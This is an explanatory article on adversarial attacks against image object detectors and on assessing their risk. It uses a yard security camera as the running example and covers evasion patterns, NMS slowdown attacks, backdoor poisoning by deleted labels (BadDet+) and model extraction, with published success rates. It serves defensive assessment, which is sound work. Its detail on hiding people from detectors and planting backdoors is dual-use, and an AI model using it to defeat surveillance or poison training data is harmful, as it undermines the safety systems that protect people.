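# Adversarial attacks on image-based object detection and how their risk is assessed

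## How an image-based object detector works and what it means to attack one

An object detector is a model that finds objects of known kinds in a digital image. It returns a set of boxes marking where the objects are, each with a class label, such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cars, security cameras, drones and factory robots rely on detectors. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks trained on images in which people have drawn and labelled the correct boxes (the "ground truth").

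An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the image, the scene or the camera that makes the detector's output wrong. It can be faint noise over the whole image, a pattern printed on a shirt or a light shone into the lens. An assessor first has to know the steps between the camera and the list of boxes, because most attacks target a particular step and some detectors don't have all of them.

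### From a street image to a list of boxes

Take a photograph 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high that shows a car, a pedestrian and a stop sign, and feed it to YOLO26, a family of detectors that the company Ultralytics released in 2026. (YOLO stands for "You Only Look Once".)

The first step is pre-processing, in which the software shrinks the photograph to fit a square of 640 by 640 pixels and fills the leftover strip with a plain colour. Each pixel consists of three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue, which the software divides by 255. Shrinking a photograph to a third of its width reduces a stop sign from 90 pixels wide to 30, which leaves the detector with less detail. Each new pixel also replaces about nine original ones, so fine noise that an attacker added to the full-size photograph may not survive.

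Next, a stack of layers called the backbone turns the pixels into coarser grids of numbers, called features, which respond to edges and textures in the early layers and to larger patterns in the later ones. Each feature depends on a wide patch of the image, so a pattern beside an object can spoil the detection of that object. In one of the backbones used in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), the patch was 228 pixels across.

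The last layers, called the "head", then produce many more candidate boxes than there are objects in the street. At 640 pixels, YOLO26 produces 8,400 candidates, one for each cell of three grids (80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20). Each candidate has four coordinates and one score per class. COCO, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs, has 80 classes, which makes 84 numbers per candidate and about 700,000 for the image.

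Some detectors also give each candidate an objectness score, which rates whether the box contains any object. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) introduced the first YOLO detector, which divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicted two boxes per cell, 98 in all. They trained its objectness score, which they called "confidence", to equal the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, or zero where there was no object. The detector multiplied this score by a class probability to get the final score for that class. YOLO26 has no separate objectness score, so its class score also indicates whether an object is present.

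The software now drops every candidate whose score is below a threshold, which is 0.25 in Ultralytics' online demonstration of YOLO26. An attacker who wants to hide the pedestrian therefore only has to push her score below the threshold, not to zero. If her highest-scoring candidate is at 0.62, it has to lose just over 0.37, while a distant pedestrian's candidate at 0.31 has to lose just over 0.06. An operator who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms makes false objects harder to plant but real ones easier to hide.

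### Overlap, and the removal of duplicates

The remaining boxes usually include several around the same car. To remove the duplicates, the software measures how much two boxes overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels, and the predicted box has the same size but sits $s$ pixels to the right. They share $100(100-s)$ pixels and together cover $100(100+s)$, so

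$$\text{IoU}=\frac{100-s}{100+s}.$$

Shifting a 100-by-100-pixel box 20 pixels sideways from the object's true box gives an intersection over union (IoU) of 80/120, or 0.67. A shift of 34 pixels gives 66/134, or 0.49. Evaluators usually require an IoU of at least 0.5 to count a box as a detection, so at 34 pixels the object counts as missed, even though a box with the right label still covers most of it. The misplaced box also counts as a false detection. Diagonal shifts lower the IoU more, with 20 pixels right and 20 down leaving only 0.47. Smaller objects tolerate less shift, so a box 20 pixels wide fails after moving 7 pixels sideways.

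Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses the same measure to remove duplicates. Within one class, the software takes the box $M$ with the highest score, compares every other box $b_i$ with it, and sets the score $s_i$ of each close neighbour to zero. Chakrabarty (2026), in *YOLO26*, writes the rule as

$$s_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } \text{IoU}(M,b_i)<N_t\\ 0 & \text{if } \text{IoU}(M,b_i)\ge N_t\end{cases}$$

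where $N_t$ is a threshold that the operator sets, 0.5 for instance. The software then moves to the best remaining box and repeats, until it has kept or deleted every box. The survivors are the final output: one box for the car, one for the pedestrian, one for the sign.

An attacker can exploit NMS in two ways. NMS keeps boxes that hardly overlap, so an attacker who shrinks the candidate boxes can fill the output with false detections. An attacker can also slow NMS down by increasing the number of boxes it has to compare. If no box suppresses another, $n$ boxes need $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 1,225 for 50 boxes and about 35 million for all 8,400.

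### One-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors

The detector just described is a one-stage detector, which predicts boxes and classes together in a single pass through the network. An attacker can target the class scores, the objectness score if the detector has one, the box coordinates, and non-maximum suppression (NMS).

A two-stage detector first finds regions that might contain an object, then classifies them. In Faster R-CNN, Ren and colleagues slide a small network over roughly 2,400 positions of the feature grid. At each position, the network scores the objectness of nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes, called anchors, for a total of over 20,000. The best 300 or so go on as "proposals" to a second stage, which classifies them and adjusts their edges. An attacker can also target the proposal step. If the attack lowers the objectness of the region around the pedestrian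 so far that no proposal covers her, the second stage cannot classify her. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe such attacks in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*. They also cite an experiment in which two-stage detectors proved harder to attack than one-stage ones, and attribute this partly to each feature in a two-stage detector depending on a smaller part of the image. Their example of a one-stage detector is YOLOv4, from 2020, so the finding is a weak guide to current models.

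The third family uses the transformer, a network design from language processing in which every element can draw on every other. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, introduced the first well-known example, DETR. It has a fixed number $N$ of slots, or "object queries", and each slot outputs either one box with a class or the answer "no object". For COCO $N$ is 100, according to the review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023), while a COCO image holds about seven objects on average, so most slots should come out empty. In training, an algorithm pairs each true object $y_i$ with exactly one slot by choosing the assignment $\sigma$ with the lowest total cost,

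$$\hat\sigma=\arg\min_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{match}}\big(y_i,\hat y_{\sigma(i)}\big),$$

where the cost is low if the class and the box both fit. Any second slot that reports the same car incurs a penalty, so the network learns not to produce duplicates, and DETR needs neither anchors nor NMS. Its successors, among them Deformable DETR, DINO, RT-DETR, D-FINE and RF-DETR, made the design faster to train or to run.

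Attacks that overload or trick NMS don't work on a detector without it, but an attacker can still target the class scores (including "no object"), the coordinates and the features. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, found that recent attacks transfer poorly to transformer detectors, meaning that images computed to fool an older type of model seldom fool these. This lowers the risk from an attacker who has to guess at the model. It doesn't show how well a transformer detector resists someone who has a copy of it, and researchers have already designed at least one attack, AFOG, for this family.

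The families now overlap, and YOLO26 shows why an assessor should ask for the exact configuration. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with two heads. The one-to-many head produces the 8,400 candidates and needs NMS. The one-to-one head learns, much as DETR does, to give a single box per object, and returns at most 300 boxes without NMS. The paper, dated June 2026, makes the one-to-one head the default. The current Ultralytics documentation instead makes the one-to-many head with NMS the default, which gains 0.6 to 0.8 points of mean average precision, the standard accuracy score. A user can switch heads with one setting, and some export formats for phones and embedded chips fall back to the NMS version automatically. Two products with the same trained weights can therefore differ in whether a slowdown attack on NMS applies to them.

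### What training minimises

A loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal parameters, written $\theta$, to make the loss small. For detectors the loss usually has three parts, which developers weight and add:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{obj}} + L_{\text{loc}}.$$

The classification loss is large when a candidate on a real object gives the right class a low probability:

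$$L_{\text{cls}}=-\sum_{i}\sum_{c} y_i^{(c)}\log \hat p_i^{(c)}.$$

Here $i$ indexes the candidates that belong to real objects and $c$ indexes the classes. $y_i^{(c)}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, and $\hat p_i^{(c)}$ is the predicted probability of class $c$.

The objectness loss compares the predicted objectness $\hat o_i$ of every candidate with the truth $o_i$, which is 1 if the box holds an object and 0 if it holds background:

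$$L_{\text{obj}}=-\sum_{i}\big[o_i\log\hat o_i+(1-o_i)\log(1-\hat o_i)\big].$$

If a candidate on the pedestrian has an objectness of 0.9, it adds 0.11 to this sum. At 0.1 it adds 2.30.

The location loss adds up the gaps between the predicted and the true coordinates,

$$L_{\text{loc}}=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in\{x,y,w,h\}}\ell\big(b_i^{(j)}-\hat b_i^{(j)}\big),$$

where $x$ and $y$ give the centre of the box, $w$ and $h$ its width and height, and $\ell$ is a function that grows with the size of the gap. Winter and colleagues use one that is quadratic for gaps below 1 and linear above.

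The terms in the training loss and their weights vary between detectors. DETR has no objectness term because it treats "no object" as another class. Carion and colleagues gave mistakes on empty slots a tenth of the usual weight because there are so many empty slots. For a similar reason, Redmon and colleagues multiplied the location term by 5 and halved the term for boxes without an object.

### A perturbation and its budget

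Training holds the image fixed and changes the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker turns this round: the parameters stay as they are, and the attacker changes the image to raise the loss. A perturbation is that change, $\delta$, and the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\theta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the image and $y$ the true boxes and labels. $L$ need not be the whole training loss. An attacker who wants objects to disappear can raise the objectness loss on real objects alone, and one who wants a particular wrong label can lower the loss for that label while raising it for the true one.

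The condition on the right is the perturbation budget, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. With a budget of $\varepsilon=10/255$, every red, green and blue value may rise or fall by at most 10 steps out of 255, or about 4% of the range. A grey pixel in the pedestrian's coat with the values (120, 120, 120) may become (130, 110, 124) but not (131, 120, 120). The budget doesn't limit how many values change, and a 640 by 640 image has over 1.2 million of them, so an attacker can make a very large number of small changes that all push the score in the same direction.

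Published budgets can be hard to compare because $\varepsilon$ doesn't always limit the same thing. Winter and colleagues point out that in one attack it is a strict limit on changes to the finished image, while in another it limits only each step of the computation. A third attack, run with $\varepsilon=5$, produced changes as large as 7. They also doubt that the largest single change is a good guide to what people notice. The measure makes little sense for a printed adversarial patch, which is a visible pattern confined to one area. The patch may use any colour the printer can produce, and its budget limits its size.

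### The ways a detector can fail

Attacks on detectors have five main outcomes.

| Outcome | In the street image | What the attacker does to the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | The pedestrian gets no box | Pushes every candidate on her below the threshold |
| Fabrication | A "person" appears on empty road | Lifts a candidate on the background above the threshold |
| Mislabelling | The stop sign gets a good box with the label "parking meter" | Lifts a wrong class score above the right one |
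| Misplaced box | The car's box sits half a car's width too far left | Shifts the coordinates, or promotes a badly placed candidate |
| Slowdown (latency attack) | The boxes are correct but arrive too late for the car to brake | Floods NMS with extra candidates |

ShiftAttack, one of the methods in the survey by Winter and colleagues, makes the detector output misplaced boxes. The candidate boxes on a car always include some poor fits, which NMS would normally delete. The attack raises their scores until one of them is the highest, and NMS then deletes the good boxes instead. Phantom Sponges slows the detector by adding large numbers of non-existent objects for NMS to sort through. It can leave the real detections in place, and in that case an operator who checks only whether the detector still finds the car would not notice the attack. Chakrabarty argues that detectors without NMS take the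 same time however many objects are in view. He draws on the vendor's published material and didn't test any attack, but the reasoning holds for the NMS step itself. Software that runs after the detector and tracks each box from frame to frame can still slow down.

Much of the theory of adversarial attacks comes from image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture, so the attacker has only one answer to change. Hiding an object from a detector requires more changes. If three candidates on the car score 0.91, 0.86 and 0.55, forcing the first down to 0.1 doesn't hide the car, because NMS then keeps the second. The attacker has to push all three below the threshold, along with any neighbouring candidate whose score the perturbation happens to raise. Training builds in this redundancy. Jocher and colleagues match up to ten candidates to each object for the one-to-many head of YOLO26,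 but only one for the one-to-one head. Whether this makes the one-to-one head easier to fool would need a test, since all the candidates share the same features and one well-chosen pattern can lower many of their scores together.

To fabricate an object, an attacker needs to push only one of the 8,400 candidates above the threshold, and can often choose which. So a detector can be hard to hide objects from but easy to flood with false alarms, and a result for one outcome doesn't carry over to another. If an attack erases the car, leaves the pedestrian alone and turns the stop sign into a parking meter, a study that counts vanished objects would record one success in three, and a study that counts mislabelled objects would also record one in three, but for a different object. A study that checks only whether the output changed would record a complete success.

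## Setting the scope of the assessment and describing the attacker

Free software can add adversarial noise to a folder of stored images in an afternoon, which makes this the easiest attack to test. The result matters only if somebody who means harm can reach the image files, and at many sites no outsider can. An assessor therefore settles who the attacker is before choosing a test. The whole assessment takes eight steps:

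1. Describe the system, from the lens to whatever acts on the detections.
2. Name the errors that would do harm.
3. Describe the people who might want to cause those errors.
4. List the paths by which each of them could do it.
5. Choose tests that follow those paths.
6. Run the tests and measure how often the errors occur, with the attack and without it.
7. Judge the defences against an attacker who knows about them.
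8. Rate the risk.

The assessor may need to revise earlier steps after carrying out later ones. For example, if a printed shirt turns out to work only while its wearer faces the camera, the assessor has to mark on the list of paths which routes through the site allow the wearer to face it.

### A camera that guards a yard

A depot, for example, might have a fenced yard that nobody may enter at night. One fixed camera, five metres up a wall, covers the 30 metres between the fence and the store, and a detector processes ten frames a second. If the detector reports a "person" with a score of at least 0.4 inside a marked zone in three consecutive frames, the software sounds an alarm. A guard then looks at the pictures and decides whether to go out.

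The description should include the alarm rule because it determines how well an attack has to work. Somebody walking at 1.5 metres a second is in view for 20 seconds, or 200 frames. If a pattern hides its wearer in 90% of those frames, the wearer is still detected in the other 20, and three detections in a row trigger the alarm. The description should also list anything else that could catch the intruder, such as a sensor on the fence, and the consequences of an unnoticed entry.

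The rule also determines which errors do harm. Vanishing is the obvious one, but mislabelling is just as bad here because the software ignores a person whom the detector calls a dog. A box misplaced outside the marked zone is equally harmful. Fabrication does harm more slowly, since a guard who gets thirty false alarms a night may mute the system. A latency attack is a minor worry because the detector would have to slow down about seventyfold before it processed fewer than three frames of a 20-second crossing. A much smaller delay could matter on a car at speed.

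### What a threat model contains

A threat model records the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, how many tries the attacker gets, and who must not notice the attack. Many of these categories come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy numbered AI 100-2. The March 2025 edition is the latest on NIST's publication page. NIST has announced an error on page x, where the index of attack numbers begins, so anyone who quotes those numbers should check them against the body of the text.

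The taxonomy lists three kinds of goal for attacks on predictive models, which include object detectors. An integrity violation makes the output wrong, an availability breakdown keeps users from getting timely and reliable results, and a privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its training data. Vanishing, fabrication, mislabelling and misplaced boxes are all integrity violations, so that category is too broad for a test plan. The plan needs a goal that specifies the object, the error and how long the error must last, such as "one person crosses the yard on foot and no alarm sounds".

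Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' knowledge using the usual white-box, grey-box and black-box levels. Their white-box attacker also knows the defences. Their grey-box attackers range from somebody who knows the architecture but not the parameters to somebody who has the whole model but not the training data. Listing each thing the attacker knows is safer, because an attacker may have the weights and still not know the score threshold or the three-frame rule. How attackers obtain this knowledge is a matter for separate tests.

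Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because such attacks need only the interfaces that a system offers for normal use. This is true of a cloud service that answers anyone's queries, but the yard camera offers outsiders no such interface. They can observe only whether a guard comes out.

The taxonomy lists six capabilities that an attacker may have:

- control of some of the training data
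- control of the model's parameters
- control of the data that the finished model receives
- control of the training labels, or the lack of it (the "label limit")
- control of the source code
- the ability to send queries and read the answers

For a camera system, the third item, access, should specify which of the image file, scene, camera or training data the attacker can reach. Someone who edits the image file can set every pixel exactly. Wearing a printed shirt gives an attacker some control over what the model receives, but distance, folds, lighting and the camera's processing alter the pattern before it reaches the detector. Someone who can touch the camera has other options, such as putting a sticker on the lens.

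The assessment needs separate figures for how many tries the attacker gets in rehearsal and in the real attack. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query-based attacks on classifiers typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. A thousand queries to an online service may cost very little, but an intruder can't make a thousand attempts to climb the same fence. An attacker who buys the same product and sets it up at home, though, can rehearse as often as they like.

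Research on adversarial examples has often required perturbations to be invisible to people, but real attackers may not care whether anyone can see them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than computing perturbations. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded over 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures of others. If nobody watches the yard's video unless the alarm sounds, an intruder can cross the yard under a bedsheet. The threat model should therefore specify who might notice an attack and when, and the test plan should include obvious disguises such as the bedsheet.

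### From categories to attack paths

The NIST taxonomy works well as a checklist. An assessor can go through its classes, such as evasion, energy-latency attacks, several kinds of poisoning and model extraction, and note why each does or doesn't apply to the yard. But the taxonomy deliberately leaves out conventional computer intrusion, and it does not show how an attacker who starts on the street would gain the capability in question.

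*ATLAS*, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE, fills much of that gap. It is arranged by tactics, which are the stages of an attack. According to *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, the May 2026 release has 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of computer intrusion, and cover steps such as stealing a password and moving through a network. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing the attack on it, are specific to AI.

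ATLAS also treats physical access as a form of access to the model. MITRE's *Physical Environment Access* defines the technique as influencing a model through the place where the system collects its data. The yard's fence is therefore part of the model's security, because it limits who can enter that place.

An assessor can use these stages to describe an attack as a sequence of steps. For example, an employee might copy the detector's weights from a server, compute an adversarial pattern, test it on the copy, print it and walk into the yard with it. Each step is also a chance to stop the attack, and securing the server may cost less than making the detector more robust. Some attacks need no adversarial pattern. Anyone who can alter the video between the camera and the detector can replay footage of the empty yard from the night before, so tests with limited pixel noise would add nothing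 to the assessment of that attacker.

Neither catalogue gives the likelihood of an attack path. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly do not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. Fifty-seven case studies are far too few to estimate how often anyone attacks a yard camera.

### Where an attack lands in an autonomous system

If the detector's output controls a machine, the assessor also has to trace how detection errors affect the software that uses that output. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) reviewed 237 papers and built three matrices for this purpose in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*.

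Their Life-cycle–Attack Matrix sorts attacks by when they happen. Data poisoning belongs to the data stage, backdoors to the training stage, and evasion and model extraction to inference, when the finished model is in use. The Exposure–Impact Matrix links a weakness of AI models to an attack and its consequence. For instance, because models need large datasets, an attacker can poison the data and thereby misguide a vehicle. Because models are similar to one another, one attack can work on many vehicles.

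The Stack–Threat Matrix assigns each attack to the perception, planning or control layer according to what the attack is meant to achieve. An adversarial T-shirt is a perception attack because the car no longer detects the pedestrian wearing it. Altering a stop sign so that the car misclassifies it as a speed limit sign is a planning attack, because the car still detects a sign but takes the wrong action.

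This rule is hard to apply consistently, and two assessors could easily file the same attack in different rows. The matrix puts an adversarial patch on a road sign under perception and an altered traffic sign under planning, although both enter through the camera and can cause the same wrong label. It also puts an attack that projects a pattern at the camera under control. It is more useful to record, for each path, where the attack enters, which determines the test, and the last layer the error reaches, which determines the harm. The yard camera has no route to plan, but the three-frame rule takes the place of planning, and the siren and the guard take the place of control.

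### Three attackers, three sets of tests

The table gives threat models for three people who might want to defeat the yard camera.

| | Insider with the weights | Visitor with a printed pattern | Supplier who handles the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cross the yard once without an alarm | Cross the yard once without an alarm | Let anyone who carries a certain mark cross, on any night |
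| Knowledge | Model, threshold, alarm rule, defences | The brand of the system at most | The training images, perhaps the type of detector |
| Access | A copy of the weights; the yard | The yard | Images and labels before training; the yard, later |
| Tries | Unlimited on the copy, one in the yard | None on the real model, one in the yard | One delivery of data, one night in the yard |
| Who must not notice | Staff at the gate | Staff at the gate | Whoever checks the images and labels |
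| NIST class | White-box evasion | Black-box evasion | Backdoor poisoning |

Testing against an insider requires the exact model in service, with its real threshold and with every defence switched on and known to the attacker. In an older edition of ATLAS, reproduced in CIRCL's *mitre atlas attack pattern*, MITRE noted that an attacker who holds parts of the production model can use them directly to craft adversarial data. The tester therefore computes a pattern for this model and camera angle, tries thousands of variants on a copy of the model, then prints the best one and walks through the yard wearing it. A purely digital test is worth running first. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason for white-box analysis is to test against the worst case, and if a well-built attack fails even with full control of the pixels in its patch, a printed one has little chance.

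The same test would exaggerate the danger from the visitor, who has to take a pattern from the internet or compute one on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. The tester should prepare patterns on several public detectors without looking at the real one, print them, and have people of different builds wear them past the camera. The same people should then repeat the walk in ordinary patterned clothes, because a busy shirt might lower the detection score by itself. The test should also include simple tricks, such as using an umbrella or a cardboard box, or crawling.

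If the insider's pattern evades the detector and the visitor's patterns don't, the two results are compatible. They suggest that the site's security depends on keeping the weights secret, and that protecting the weights may reduce the risk more than replacing the detector would.

Neither set of tests covers the supplier. Suppose a firm labels 20,000 photographs of the yard by drawing boxes round the people. It could plant a backdoor without touching the finished model or computing a perturbation for it, because the operator's own training run would build in the weakness. Tests for this attack therefore have to start with the training data. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data the finished model receives, so this threat model must also include the person who later walks in with the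 mark that triggers the backdoor.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is in view. In the simplest version for a detector, the attacker adds a small blue square to some of the people in the training images and deletes the bounding boxes that label them. The network learns to detect people but to treat anyone with a blue square as background. On images without the square, it works almost as well as a network trained on unaltered data.

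Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, built a stronger version for an attacker who controls the training process as well as the data, such as a contractor who delivers a finished model. They add a penalty to the usual detection loss:

$$L = L_{\text{det}} + \lambda \sum_{j} -\log\big[1-\sigma(z_j-\tau)\big].$$

The sum runs over predicted boxes that overlap an object with the trigger. $z_j$ is the raw score that box $j$ gives to the object's true class, $\tau$ is a limit, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Before weighting, a raw score 3 above the limit gives a penalty of 3.05, while one 3 below it gives 0.05. Training therefore lowers the true class's score wherever the trigger appears. The ordinary loss moves the box towards another class or background, so the same method produces both mislabelling and vanishing.

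The researchers trained four detectors to find traffic signs and to miss any sign with a blue square on it. They tested the detectors on images with the square pasted in and on photographs of real signs carrying a real trigger. For comparison, they trained detectors on data altered only by pasting in squares and deleting boxes, which is all the yard's supplier could do. The table gives their results for triggers in fixed positions. Clean mAP is the mean average precision on images without triggers.

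| Detector | Clean mAP, no backdoor | BadDet+: clean mAP | BadDet+: signs missed, pasted / real trigger | Deleted boxes only: clean mAP | Deleted boxes only: signs missed, pasted / real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 58.5 | 56.4 | 94% / 60% | 55.3 | 59% / 15% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.3 | 54.0 | 95% / 62% | 50.4 | 4% / 1% |
| DINO | 59.3 | 53.2 | 98% / 85% | 56.3 | 94% / 70% |
| YOLOv5 | 60.9 | 57.2 | 93% / 66% | 54.9 | 65% / 36% |

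Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone are an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in a detector. That is right across the four models as a whole, but it should not reassure an operator who uses DINO, the only transformer detector in the table. Deleting boxes hid 70% of the real signs from DINO and lowered its accuracy by three points. Winter and colleagues had found that computed perturbations transfer poorly to transformer detectors, so switching to one might protect the yard against the visitor but leave it more exposed to the supplier. One transformer model is limited evidence for that, but it is a good reason to test both attacks.

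The study also found that earlier work counted a mislabelling as successful even if the detector still reported the correct label in a second box. On COCO images, an older attack called BadDet gave the attacker's label to over 99% of the triggered objects, but the detectors also reported the correct label for 45 to 76% of them. BadDet+ cut that to about 3% or less. This difference decides whether the attack would work in the yard, because one remaining "person" box per frame is enough to sound the alarm.

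The usual tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Accuracy tests use images without the trigger, and on such images BadDet+ reduced accuracy by between one and six points for traffic signs. An operator who receives only the finished model has no clean version to compare it with, and would probably attribute a small loss to ordinary training. Robustness tests on a clean model of the same design cannot reveal the backdoor either, because it is in the weights of the delivered model.

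Robustness tests on the delivered model are poorly suited to finding a planted trigger, and good resistance to computed patterns is no evidence that there isn't one. If the trigger is a bright blue coat, for example, noise limited to 10 steps per colour value can't produce it from a grey coat. A patch test may use any colour and might produce something like the trigger, but the tester would see only a patch that works, which also happens with clean models.

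Vassilev and colleagues describe checks for backdoors that search the training data for outliers, try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, or inspect the model itself. Each check makes its own assumptions, and most were built for image classifiers and for triggers with a fixed pattern. They also cite a result that, without some assumption about the attack, no method can distinguish a backdoor from features that occur naturally in the data. No single check can therefore rule out every possible trigger in a model.

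To check the yard's supplier, the operator could sensibly start by running an independent detector over the delivered images, listing every person who has no box, and looking for something those people share. This would catch deleted boxes but miss an attack called Align, which places triggers in the background of the training images and leaves the labels alone. When Dunnett and colleagues varied the size of Align's triggers, it hid 55 to 80% of the objects on COCO. So the operator should also look for marks that recur across the images, and retrain without the supplier's data to see whether the new model disagrees with the original on people who carry such a mark.

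Briefly retraining a model on a few trusted images does not reliably remove a backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored traffic-sign models on 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the vanishing attack still hid more than 40% of the signs that carried a trigger.

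## What information attackers seek about a detector and how its leakage is tested

Of the three people who might want to defeat the yard camera, only the insider starts with the weights. The visitor knows the brand at most and has to find out the rest, perhaps from a manual or by buying the same camera. Because the visitor only wants to cross the yard undetected, leaked details about thresholds or camera angles matter only as far as they make a missed detection more likely. Other people want the information itself. A competitor may want a working copy of the detector without paying anyone to label 20,000 photographs, and somebody else may want to know who appears in them. A copied model or an exposed training photograph does harm even if the detector never misses anyone.

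### Information that helps to cause a missed detection

| Information | What an attacker can do with it | How an attacker may learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture family | Choose a similar model to rehearse on; check for an NMS step | Product documents, licence notices, the public base model |
| Weights | Compute the effect of every pixel and rehearse without limit | Device firmware, a stolen file |
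| Class list | Choose a wrong label that the system ignores | Documents, queries with pictures of likely objects |
| Input size and pre-processing | Make a pattern coarse enough to survive shrinking | Firmware, documents for the base model |
| Thresholds | Know how far a score has to fall | Default settings, repeated queries |
| Returned scores | See whether a small change to the image helped | The interface itself |
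| Camera position and frame rate | Design for the right angle and distance; count the frames to beat | Looking at the camera, its data sheet |
| What happens after detection | Know how many missed frames are enough | Manuals, staff, watching the system react |

A detector's weights are the most valuable information to an attacker. With the weights and the architecture, an attacker can calculate the gradient of the loss, which shows the direction to change each pixel. *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks*, part of the documentation for the HEART library of robustness-testing tools, notes that attacks with this knowledge can still fail. An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by querying the detector many times, so the number of queries becomes the main constraint.

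An attacker may learn much of this without stealing anything. If the vendor built the yard detector by retraining YOLO26 on yard photographs, anyone can download the original model, along with its usual input size and default thresholds. The input size matters for a printed pattern because the pattern's finest details disappear when the software shrinks the image. Queries can also reveal a threshold that the vendor has changed. If a service returns thousands of boxes and none scores below 0.40, its threshold is almost certainly 0.40.

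To test for these leaks, the operator can give someone without inside knowledge a shop-bought unit and a fixed amount of time to fill in the table, noting where each answer came from and what it took to get. Whatever they find belongs in the visitor's threat model. The camera's position belongs there even if the tester doesn't report it, because nobody can keep it secret.

In *Understanding Black-Box Attacks Against Object Detectors from a User's Perspective*, a review from the Norwegian university NTNU, Midtlid (2022) analysed 29 black-box attacks by the knowledge they need, their consequences, how widely they apply and possible countermeasures. More than half were highly generalisable, and more than half of the recent ones had no published test against any countermeasure. An attacker whose method works on many detectors has less need for the details of any one of them, so keeping the architecture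 secret is weak protection by itself. Secrecy may matter more for transformer detectors, because attacks transfer poorly to them.

### Copying the model

In model extraction, the attacker sends images to a detector and uses its predictions in place of human annotations to train a new model. *Bounding-box Watermarking* (2024) describes the attack on a cloud service that returns only a class and a box for each object.

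A classifier gives some answer to any image, even noise, but a detector usually returns nothing for images unlike those in its training set, so the attacker needs images similar to that set. *Imitated Detectors* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) makes most of them with an image generator. *MEAOD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that the attacker has plenty of real, unlabelled images from a similar setting.

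Li and colleagues trained their target detectors on COCO and on nuImages, a collection of driving scenes, and gave the attacker images from two other collections. The attacker could make 10,000 queries. It used the first 6,000 on images where the unfinished copy's predictions of an object's class or position were least certain, and the other 4,000 on web search images of classes that had come up too rarely. The method then discarded boxes with low scores and added objects that the copy detected consistently at several image sizes.

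The table gives the results for copies built as YOLOv5 models. The accuracy is mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5.

| Original detector | COCO: original | COCO: copy | nuImages: original | nuImages: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.641 | 0.457 (71%) | 0.719 | 0.579 (81%) |
| YOLOv7 | 0.697 | 0.454 (65%) | 0.794 | 0.576 (73%) |
| YOLOv3 | 0.653 | 0.424 (65%) | 0.742 | 0.552 (74%) |
| Fast R-CNN | 0.554 | 0.447 (81%) | 0.615 | 0.523 (85%) |

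According to the paper's abstract, the copies reached over 70% of the original's performance, but five of the twelve combinations tested fell short. With up to 25,000 queries, performance levelled off at about 86% of the original's. Knowing the original's architecture made little difference. When the original was a YOLOv7 model trained on driving scenes, a YOLOv7 copy reached 70% of its accuracy and a YOLOv5 copy 73%. The choice of images mattered more. On COCO, a YOLOv5 copy made with random images reached 62% of a YOLOv5 original's accuracy, compared with 71% for the full method.

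A copy's score as a percentage of the original's is a poor measure of how much leaked. On COCO, the copies all scored between 0.42 and 0.46 whichever detector they imitated, so the copy of the weakest detector had the highest percentage. A tester should also train a model of the same design on public labels, without querying the original. If that model scores as well as the copy, the queries gave the attacker little of commercial value.

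*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), which covers model stealing in general, distinguishes a copy's accuracy at the task from its fidelity, meaning how closely its predictions match the original's on realistic inputs. A competitor wants an accurate copy, but an intruder who plans to rehearse on the copy needs it to match the original, including its mistakes. If the original misses a crouching person and the copy detects her, rehearsing on the copy won't show the intruder that crouching works against the original.

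Li and colleagues reported no measure of agreement. One simple option is to run both models on the same new images and pair up boxes that have the same class and an IoU of at least 0.5. If the original returns $n_f$ boxes, the copy returns $n_g$ and $m$ pairs match, then

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{2m}{n_f+n_g}.$$

With 100 boxes from the original, 90 from the copy and 72 matching pairs, agreement is 144/190, or 0.76.

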